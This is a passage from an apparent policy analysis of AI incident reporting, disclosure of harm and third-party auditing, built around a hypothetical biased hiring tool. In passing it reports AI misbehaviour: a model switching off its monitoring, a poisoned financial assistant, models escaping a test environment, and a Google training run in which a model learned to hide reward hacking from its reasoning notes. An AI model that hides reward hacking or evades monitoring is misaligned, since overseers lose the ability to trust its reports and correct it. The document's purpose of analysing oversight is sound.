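Very little of the delay came from the legal deadlines. A check after three months, with 3,000 applications, would probably have shown much the same ratio, with an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.88. Pellam had committed internally to a review if any customer's ratio fell below 0.85, but nobody was calculating the ratio. Because the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has some reason not to look for one. The separate duty to monitor a system after release is therefore at least as important as the fifteen-day deadline.

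### What an investigator can find out

Pellam's comparison works because it holds both versions of the tool. Other investigators would have less to go on. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations by what the investigator can reach:

| Access | Evidence | Typical methods | Confidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Model weights, training data and training settings, as well as the logs | Tracing behaviour to training examples; comparing the weights with an earlier version | High |
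| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, settings and stored documents, but not the underlying model | Matching up the logs; rerunning inputs on the parts within reach | Medium |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | Sending test inputs; building an imitation of the model | Low |

In a hypothetical example, a financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm using the assistant can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its policy checks ran as configured. An outside regulator can show that the behaviour was systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs. By then, the provider has updated the model.

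In the Shortlister case, Pellam has grey-box access to Arkwell's model and can show that part-time work lowers the score, but only Arkwell could look inside the model for the reason. The Irish authority might start with little more than Halvern's figures, though it can demand Pellam's documentation.

The evidence also disappears at different speeds. The contents of a processor's memory may last for less than one request, and the full prompt sent to the model is usually lost unless someone logged it. Logs last longer, and stored documents can change from day to day. Weights and training data are the most stable and often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can get. They also call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and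 the exact model, settings and data that produced it. If Arkwell only reported a version number, that wouldn't prove that Halvern's January scores came from that version.

The confidence levels are a reasonable guide, but they come from a position paper whose workflow nobody has evaluated across a set of real investigations. Even with white-box access, tracing behaviour to training data gives approximate results that are hard to reproduce, and the paper treats them as indications rather than proof.

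### Confidential reports

There seem to be no public figures yet on how many incidents companies have reported under these laws. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for California's reporting portal, accepts reports from developers and the public but gives no totals. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027. Almost nothing has fallen under the EU's reporting duty so far.

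Even then, the public will see little. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Illinois exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. Both states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, which Illinois must produce by 1 January 2029 and every year after. Officials can pass individual reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Article 73 does not require publication either.

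Keeping incident reports confidential protects security and encourages candour. A report on how a model got around its monitoring could help someone repeat the method, and a report on stolen weights could reveal a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed. A company that expects its report to become public will have its lawyers remove its guesses about the cause, although early guesses are often what an authority most needs. But confidentiality does not protect a company from enforcement. In Illinois, the Attorney General both receives the reports and seeks the penalties, so a developer still has a reason to write cautiously.

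The main cost is that nobody else learns in time. If a model finds a way around a common monitoring tool in February 2028, other developers using that tool might see nothing from Illinois until the following January, and then only in aggregated form. Anonymity is also difficult with so few frontier developers. A summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal the company, and one that hides the company may leave out the lesson. (Companies can also publish incidents themselves or add them to public databases.)

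The government itself may also receive too little information. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California still needs to ensure that it gets enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since the state's definition did not require OpenAI to report it, even in confidence.

The public can still learn from confidential reports. NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports from pilots and others, removes identifying details and publishes many of them. The Illinois agency could try something similar without a new law, because its annual report may include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, as long as this does not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law.

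## Deciding what to publish about adverse effects

By the end of January 2030, Halvern, Pellam and the Irish authority know that Shortlister 1.2 ranked women lower because it marked down part-time work, but the women who applied don't. The AI Act doesn't require Halvern or Pellam to publish anything. Halvern is publicly owned, however, so a journalist could probably get the figures through a freedom of information request. Paragraph 109 of the treaty's Explanatory Report suggests public reporting "where appropriate" but doesn't specify when that is.

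### When a public report is appropriate

Of the Council of Europe's four factors for rating a risk, severity, duration and reversibility carry over to harm that has already happened, while probability drops out. Privacy, security and trade secrets also have to be weighed. In practice, an organisation can work through six questions:

1. How severe and widespread is the harm, and can anyone still undo it?
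2. Can the affected people do something with the information?
3. Do other organisations run the same system, or build on the same model?
4. Would publication help an attacker?
5. Would it expose a victim?
6. Would a partial or delayed report do the job?

The first three questions help the organisation decide whether to publish, and the others determine how much to publish and when. A reasonable rule is to publish if the harm is serious or widespread and the answer to question 2 or 3 is yes. Security or privacy risks rarely justify publishing nothing, because the organisation can usually leave out the dangerous details.

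Halvern has a strong case for publishing, mainly because of question 2. Pellam's comparison of the two versions implies that the update kept recruiters from opening about 130 women's applications in a year. Halvern receives about 500 applications from women each month, so each month of delay puts another 500 past Ireland's usual six-month limit for discrimination claims. Those 500 include about 11 that recruiters would have opened under the old version but didn't under the new one.

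The rule gives different answers in other cases:

| Event | Publish? | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlister 1.2 ranks women lower at Halvern | Yes, promptly | Anything that identifies an applicant |
| The tool misreads one CV, and a recruiter corrects the score the next day | No, but tell the applicant | |
| The same fault affects a clinic with twelve applicants a year | Yes, pooled with other customers' results | The clinic's own figures |
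| Arkwell's model switches off part of its monitoring, and nobody suffers an injury | Yes, a short notice now and the details after a fix | The method, until developers can block it |

At the clinic, a statement that one woman with a career gap missed an interview could identify her to everyone who works there. Arkwell's case is a borderline adverse effect, since nobody was harmed, but other developers may use the same monitoring tool. Security researchers have long dealt with this problem by giving a software company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. Arkwell could also set a fixed end date, because a promise to publish "once our investigation is complete" could delay publication indefinitely.

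### Forecasts and records of harm

Companies and governments publish several kinds of document about AI risk, and most of them contain little about harm that has happened.

| Form | Who publishes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report or system card | The developer, when it releases a model | Mostly forecasts, based on tests of what the model could do |
| Notice of harm | The provider or deployer, after the event | Harm that happened |
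| Government summary | California from 2027, Illinois from 2029 | Incidents that developers reported, anonymised and combined |
| Incident database | Non-profits, researchers and the OECD | Mostly harm that happened, taken largely from news reports |
| Hiroshima Process report | Companies that volunteer | Descriptions of how the company manages risk |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is typical of recent system cards. In more than ninety pages, the company assesses whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computers or manipulate people, and whether its developers could lose control of it. These assessments are important when a company decides whether to release a model, but someone harmed by an earlier model would find little in them about what went wrong.

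The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, such as the type and severity of the harm and who suffered it. The framework is a voluntary template that governments and database operators can adopt to keep their records consistent. Pellam could fill it in for Shortlister, with or without publishing the result.

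In October 2023, the G7 countries adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD collects companies' answers to a questionnaire about the code and has published them as the Hiroshima Process reports since April 2025. The questions cover how a company identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents, but a company can answer them all without mentioning any incidents.

Incident databases are the closest thing to a public record of AI harm. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 for 2024 in the previous year's edition. The count doesn't measure how common harm is, because it depends on what journalists and volunteers notice. A fake video of a politician will probably enter a database within days, but a hiring tool that leaves 130 applications unopened might never enter one, since no applicant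 can see the pattern from her own rejection.

California considered a more systematic approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the state could have set up a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and medicines. Instead, SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and gives the public the yearly summary.

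### The legal minimum in three states

The Illinois General Assembly requires every frontier developer to publish seven items before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model: its website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns risk. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more:

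- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own frontier AI framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

California's SB 53 has the same two lists, and New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on both.

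Neither list includes harm that has already happened. Suppose Arkwell learns in 2030 that its model has led several hiring tools to mark down part-time workers, and then releases a new version. It could publish a complete transparency report without mentioning the problem. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't close this gap either. Its signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

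A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. This ban also covers statements outside the transparency report, so a statement in an interview or a blog post could break it. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt. A false claim that a model treats women and men equally in hiring would fall outside the ban, because unfair hiring isn't a catastrophic risk, though ordinary consumer-protection law might still apply.

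Developers may redact the documents they publish, but only where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits aren't on the list. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows. Arkwell might mark a cut in one of these ways:

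- "Two pages removed: the prompts that led the model to switch off its monitoring. Users could repeat the method on systems that still have the flaw."
- "Removed for confidentiality reasons."

The first version explains what kind of information is missing and why. The second probably doesn't comply, because confidentiality alone isn't a permitted ground. Even when a redaction is well described, readers can't check whether it was necessary, but from 2028 the auditor that Illinois requires will see the unredacted text.

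### What companies have published so far

In the broadest measurement, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company disclosed adequately. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the researchers compiled the other six. They then let the companies respond.

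The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a very high one.

The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy, and that four of the companies were new, including the two lowest scorers. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

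For adverse impacts, the choice of indicators reveals more than the scores. The 2025 edition added one indicator on whether a company discloses major security incidents and another on misuse, and it also has one for an assessment of the model's benefits. But none of the 100 indicators deals specifically with harm from ordinary use, so a developer could get full marks without publishing anything about a fault like Shortlister's. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of qualities such as fairness.

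The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it shows what companies did when publication was voluntary. Critics had already complained about late and missing reports. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

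Such disputes have become more serious now that the law is in force. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported allegations by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework the law requires, promising to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing tiers for any of them.

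OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 with assessments under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. OpenAI can therefore argue that it did the promised work on cyberattacks under a different policy. The argument is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. Outsiders most wanted to see a loss-of-control assessment, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that July.

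There seems to be no public count of how many developers met SB 53's requirements in its first year. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, produced a guide to implementing the law rather than a scorecard. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and the government checks their claims. California has still to decide how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort the incident information that comes in. (One of the guide's writers has since joined the state office that receives those reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

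Methods for checking compliance are still undeveloped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In the OpenAI dispute, roughly as this advocacy group had predicted, a non-profit compared two sets of public documents and a magazine reported the mismatch.

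### An unfavourable finding from Google

Companies sometimes publish findings that they could have kept quiet. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that included a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. This reasoning is the notes that a model produces before it answers, which developers read to spot bad behaviour.

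*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the notes, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the notes, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

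Anyone who read only the notes would have concluded that the model was behaving better. Other developers train models in similar ways and could make the same mistake, so the finding does well on question 3, and it exposes no victim. It was also fairly easy to admit, because the run was small and was not part of a released model, and the result supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A company would find it harder to publish a similar finding about a product used by millions of people.

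### The case for and against publishing

Supporters of publication argue that outsiders have no other way to check on a company. Rejected applicants can't inspect Shortlister, and authorities with confidential files may be slow, understaffed or reluctant to act. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards only because OpenAI had published both. Publication also informs those nobody thought to notify, such as a hospital in another country that uses the same tool. Expecting to publish bad results also gives a company another reason to prevent them.

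Opponents can point to the same dispute, since OpenAI got into trouble because it had promised specific tiers. A company with a vaguer framework would have given its critics fewer specific promises to cite. Voluntary reporting also rewards selective disclosure. A company can publish a mistake from a small experiment and withhold a worse one in a product, and readers may then think it more candid than a rival that published neither. Publishing some details also helps attackers.

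Of the objections to publishing, legal exposure will worry Halvern's managers most. The Workplace Relations Commission, which hears discrimination claims in Ireland, can usually award up to €13,000 to someone who applied for a job and didn't get it. If 130 women each won that amount, Halvern would owe €1.69 million. All 6,000 women who applied would learn from a public notice that they might have a claim. Private individuals can't sue under the Illinois act, as Morrison Foerster notes, but a claimant could still use a published admission as evidence under another law.

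This objection explains why companies stay silent better than it justifies their silence. The women have claims whether or not Halvern publishes, and keeping quiet would save it money mostly because people would never learn that they had a claim. The objection is stronger for early guesses about a cause, which may be wrong. In aviation, US law keeps accident investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, and lawmakers could protect preliminary findings about AI incidents similarly.

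Pellam could reduce selective disclosure with little effort by setting its publication rule before anything goes wrong, just as it sets a test threshold before the test. For example, it could promise customers to publish a notice within thirty days whenever an update pushes a selection ratio below 0.80 for more than a hundred people. Pellam could still break the promise, but it would be harder to claim that a bad result wasn't worth reporting.

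### Two notices about the same incident

On Friday 1 February 2030, Halvern might publish this notice on its careers page and email it to everyone who applied during the period:

> **Fault in how we ranked job applications, January 2029 to January 2030**
>
> From January 2029 until 18 January 2030, we ranked applications with a tool called Shortlister, version 1.2. This version took about five points off applications that showed part-time work. We received about 6,000 applications from men and 6,000 from women. Our recruiters opened 20% of the men's applications and 15% of the women's. Tests suggest that recruiters would have opened about 130 more applications from women with the previous version. We found the fault after an applicant complained. We have stopped using this version, told the regulator and re-ranked the applications for open vacancies. If you applied during this period, you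 can ask for a recruiter to read your application. If someone else already has the job, we will consider you for the next similar vacancy. You can also complain to the Workplace Relations Commission, normally within six months of our decision. We do not yet know whether the fault affected other groups, such as disabled applicants. We will publish what we find by 29 March.

A more defensive organisation might publish this instead:

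> **An update on our recruitment technology**
>
> Halvern is committed to fair and inclusive recruitment. Through our ongoing monitoring, we recently found an issue with a third-party tool that may have affected how a limited number of applications appeared to recruiters. We worked quickly with our supplier to resolve it. Applicants do not need to do anything.

One claim in the second notice is plainly false, because Halvern wasn't monitoring the ratio and learned of the problem from a nurse's complaint. Most of the rest is hard to call untrue. "A limited number" could describe 130 applications, or all 12,000 that the faulty version ranked. "May have affected" was a fair description on 18 January, but by February Pellam had tested the tool and found the cause. The notice also leaves out the dates, the name of the tool, part-time work and any mention of women, so a nurse who applied in September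 can't tell that the notice concerns her, and another employer can't tell that it should check its own results. The last sentence is the most harmful, because a woman who believes it may miss her six-month deadline.

The useful notice also leaves out the nurse's identity. It leaves out the word "discrimination" because nobody has yet decided whether Halvern could legally justify the practice. It mentions the part-time penalty, but this won't help future applicants game the tool, since Halvern no longer uses that version. Halvern also had to choose between two figures: the 300 extra applications from women that recruiters would have opened at the men's rate, and the roughly 130 that trace back to the update. The smaller figure is the right one for a notice about the fault. Readers can work out the larger one from the two opening rates and the number of applications, which are in the notice.

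Halvern's notice won't reach people who applied to Pellam's other customers. Pellam should publish its own notice, with the version number, the dates of release and withdrawal, the size of the part-time penalty and a simple way for employers to calculate their own ratios. It needn't name Halvern, although anyone who has read both notices will make the connection.

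## Choosing an independent auditor and setting the scope

In spring 2030 Pellam finishes Shortlister 1.3, and Halvern agrees to install it only after an independent audit. Illinois law has required Arkwell, which supplies the tool's language model, to hire an auditor every year since 2028. Each company has to decide what the auditor will check before it can tell who is qualified.

### What to check

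An audit can cover compliance with a law, the truth of a developer's claims, the behaviour of one system, or the controls of a whole organisation. The scope determines which auditors are competent to do the work and how much a favourable report means.

| Subject | Example | Who is competent | What a favourable report means | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a law | Did Arkwell do what the Illinois act requires? | Compliance auditors and lawyers, with AI safety specialists | Arkwell met the act's requirements | Whether meeting them makes anyone safer |
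| Truth of a claim | Is the selection ratio in Shortlister's technical file correct? | Statisticians and engineers who can rerun the test | The figure was right for that version and those data | Anything Pellam didn't claim |
| Behaviour of one system | Does version 1.3 mark down part-time work? | Testers who know language models and recruitment | The tool met the stated criteria in the tests | Later versions and other uses |
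| The organisation's controls | Would Pellam notice if an update went wrong? | Auditors experienced with internal controls | The procedures existed and staff followed them | Whether the tool treats people fairly today |

An auditor whose expertise doesn't fit the subject can produce an accurate report that is nearly useless. An accounting firm could confirm that Pellam has a procedure for reviewing updates but be unable to tell whether the reviews would catch anything. A machine-learning laboratory might find a part-time penalty in a day but never ask whether anyone calculates customers' selection ratios. The year-long fault at Halvern came from both technical and procedural failures, so Pellam needs an auditor who can look for both.

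*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends auditing the whole organisation at the largest developers. The audit would verify the company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. It would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The paper warns against "abstraction errors", such as judging a company's overall risk from a test of one model. A test of the public product would miss harm done inside the company by a model that never went on sale.

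### The Illinois audit clause

The Illinois General Assembly requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The clause sets four conditions for the engagement:

- The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could therefore qualify.
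- The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

The auditor must then produce a report with seven parts:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for them, and any recommendations for improvement;
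3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them enough authority;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

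Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still apply the permitted redactions, so officials may never see the full text. However, another section exempts officials' unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to have some. The clause sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

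The audit covers only the requirements of "this Section", the part of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, misleading statements and redactions. An auditor would check whether Arkwell followed its own framework's procedures for incidents. But the 72-hour rule for reporting critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the clause doesn't require the auditor to check whether Arkwell told the state in time. Oddly, Illinois will accept a federal regime as a substitute for its own only if that regime also requires audits of incident reporting.

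The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the framework is any good. Arkwell's framework puts a model in the upper tier for cyberattacks if it breaks into three of ten simulated networks. The auditor has to find out whether Arkwell ran the test and acted on the result, but not whether three is a sensible threshold. Suppose the framework requires this test before every release, and Arkwell tests only nine of the ten models it releases in a year. The auditor would probably report the missed test as a material deviation, then decide whether nine out of ten is "substantial" compliance, which the act doesn't define.

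The same section also bans misleading statements, which makes the audit somewhat more demanding than this suggests. The auditor has to consider whether Arkwell's public statements about catastrophic risk were true. If Arkwell announces that its model broke into only one network, the auditor has good reason to ask for the test results.

### Two California laws and two proposals

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Neither requires any company to have an audit.

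The first is a scheme for recognising expert auditors. Under CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. As the bill went through, the legislature weakened the legal protection developers would get from using one. In an early version, certification was a defence if someone sued over harm from an AI model. A later version instead presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

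The second law regulates auditors directly. From 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list the California laws they audit under, so the rule would cover a check on Arkwell's compliance with SB 53 but apparently not an audit done only for Illinois. The auditor's report must also state what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access or evidence. The Illinois list doesn't explicitly include this requirement, but Arkwell's auditor would do well to add it.

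The federal proposal goes further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of check:

- A yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework.
- An ongoing assessment for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years. A verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months.

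Arkwell earned $2 billion in 2027, so it would probably need only the compliance audit. For the biggest companies, the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition addresses whether the framework works, but it leaves verifiers a lot of discretion. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether faster medical research outweighs a small chance of an engineered epidemic.

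LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and shows the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July 2026. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The newest proposal, California's AB 1, would place state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes the bill, which was introduced on 7 December 2026. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk both before using a model internally and before releasing it, and the state could issue emergency orders. The House draft that would temporarily override state AI laws could conflict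 with parts of California's plans, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Outside checks in the EU

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for twenty business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The commitment covers model evaluations, so a signatory can meet it without an audit of its organisation.

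High-risk systems go through a conformity assessment before sale. The provider of a hiring tool, such as Pellam, does this assessment itself. Pellam checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows compliance, and that its actual design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

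Pellam's self-assessment isn't an audit, because nobody independent takes part. In 2028 Pellam completed the procedure and sold a tool despite having measured its penalty for career gaps. The signed declaration still has some value, because Pellam cannot later deny that it took responsibility for compliance.

| Law, bill or code | Status in December 2026 | Who needs an outside check | Who picks the auditor or evaluator |
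|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | The client, if it wants a designated auditor |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Nobody | The client, from registered auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Large and very large developers | The developer; from licensed verifiers for the adequacy check |
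| ASSURE Act | Bill, just introduced | Developers spending over $100 million a year | The state |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with exceptions | The signatory |
| EU conformity assessment | Applies to hiring tools from December 2027 | Some biometric systems and regulated products, but not hiring tools | The provider, from notified bodies |

### Levels of assurance

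Two audits of the same subject can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how much each auditor relied on what the company told them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers this difference.

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | All frontier developers, as a baseline |
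| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Pilots first; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Research and later pilots; not yet feasible |

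AAL-1 has been described as the peak of current practice. Anyone reading a favourable audit of a frontier developer in the next few years should therefore assume that a company determined to deceive its auditor might have succeeded.

The levels are useful mainly because they require an auditor to state the limits of its conclusion in writing. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, since an update can make an accurate report misleading within days. Some of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain work from its proposals, but the paper also proposes a body that could withdraw these organizations' accreditation.

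### Who pays, selects and dismisses

Auditors can be honest and still depend on a client's goodwill, so the terms of the engagement matter more than assurances about integrity.

In most of these schemes the company pays its own auditor. The Illinois ban on result-based fees stops Arkwell from paying a bonus for a favorable report, but an auditor who writes a harsh one may lose next year's contract. If an audit firm earns $7.5 million a year and $3 million of that comes from Arkwell, losing the contract would cost it 40% of its income. The international ethics code for accountants calls for extra safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees two years running. Illinois sets no such threshold. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models. One possibility is for a public body to pay auditors from a levy on all large developers.

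It is also unclear whether a "financial interest" under the Illinois act includes other paid work, such as advising Arkwell on its framework. CalMatters' text of AB 1405 is more specific. Auditors may not evaluate systems or processes that they materially designed or operated for the client. Former employees of a client must wait twelve months after leaving before they audit matters for which they had significant responsibility there. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the client until the audit ends. An earlier version also banned auditors from joining the client for a year after the audit, but the enacted law lets them start the day after it ends. Brundage and colleagues would impose a waiting period both on client employees who become auditors and on auditors who join a client.

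A company that selects its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would limit the largest companies' choice to licensed verifiers, while the ASSURE Act would have the state assign their auditors. State assignment protects independence better, but it requires officials who can recognise a good evaluator and enough good evaluators to assign.

Dismissal of the auditor gets the least attention. The Illinois clause doesn't prohibit ending an audit early, and the developer doesn't have to publish a report it never received. Arkwell might see an unfavorable draft, end the contract and hire another auditor. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would make this harder for the largest developers, because a verifier would have to send each report to the government and the company at the same time. Until a law requires similar protection, Arkwell's board could write into the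 contract that only the board can dismiss the auditor, that it must give written reasons, and that the auditor may send its unfinished findings to the Attorney General.

### What internal audit can add

An internal auditor is an employee who checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work is under review. At Arkwell, internal auditors could watch a training run for months, whereas an outside firm might visit for a few weeks. Internal auditors know which records are reliable, and staff can bring concerns to them. They can tell the board about a problem in time to delay a release.

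Internal auditors can't do much to reassure outsiders, because their employer controls their careers and can keep their reports secret. Internal and outside audits work best together. If Arkwell's internal auditors check every model release, the outside auditor can repeat a sample of their checks and spend the remaining time on whatever the internal auditors were least willing or able to examine. Pellam, with a staff of forty, can't afford an internal audit department, but it could ask an engineer from another team to check each release against the planned limits and report directly to the board.

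### Competence and accreditation

Most buyers can't judge an auditor's technical skill, so they look for a certificate. They should find out what it covers. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These include requirements for the competence of their auditors and the time they need for an audit. A national accreditation body checks the certifier, which then checks the company.

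If Pellam gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, Halvern can be fairly confident that Pellam has a working system for managing AI risks. The certificate wouldn't show whether Shortlister 1.3 ranks women lower. An auditor's accreditation as a testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 is a better sign that it can test for this, provided the accreditation covers the relevant kind of test. Many capable AI testers have no accreditation, so Halvern should also ask for a previous report and the names of the people who would do the work.

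Registration in California will be weaker evidence. The state must say publicly that it does not recommend or endorse registered auditors, although it can investigate complaints and remove offenders. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards. Those standards are strict about conflicts of interest but were not written for testing AI models.

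The FRONTIER Act's licence would be harder to get and to keep. Applicants would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report every doubt. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be their main incentive to be careful.

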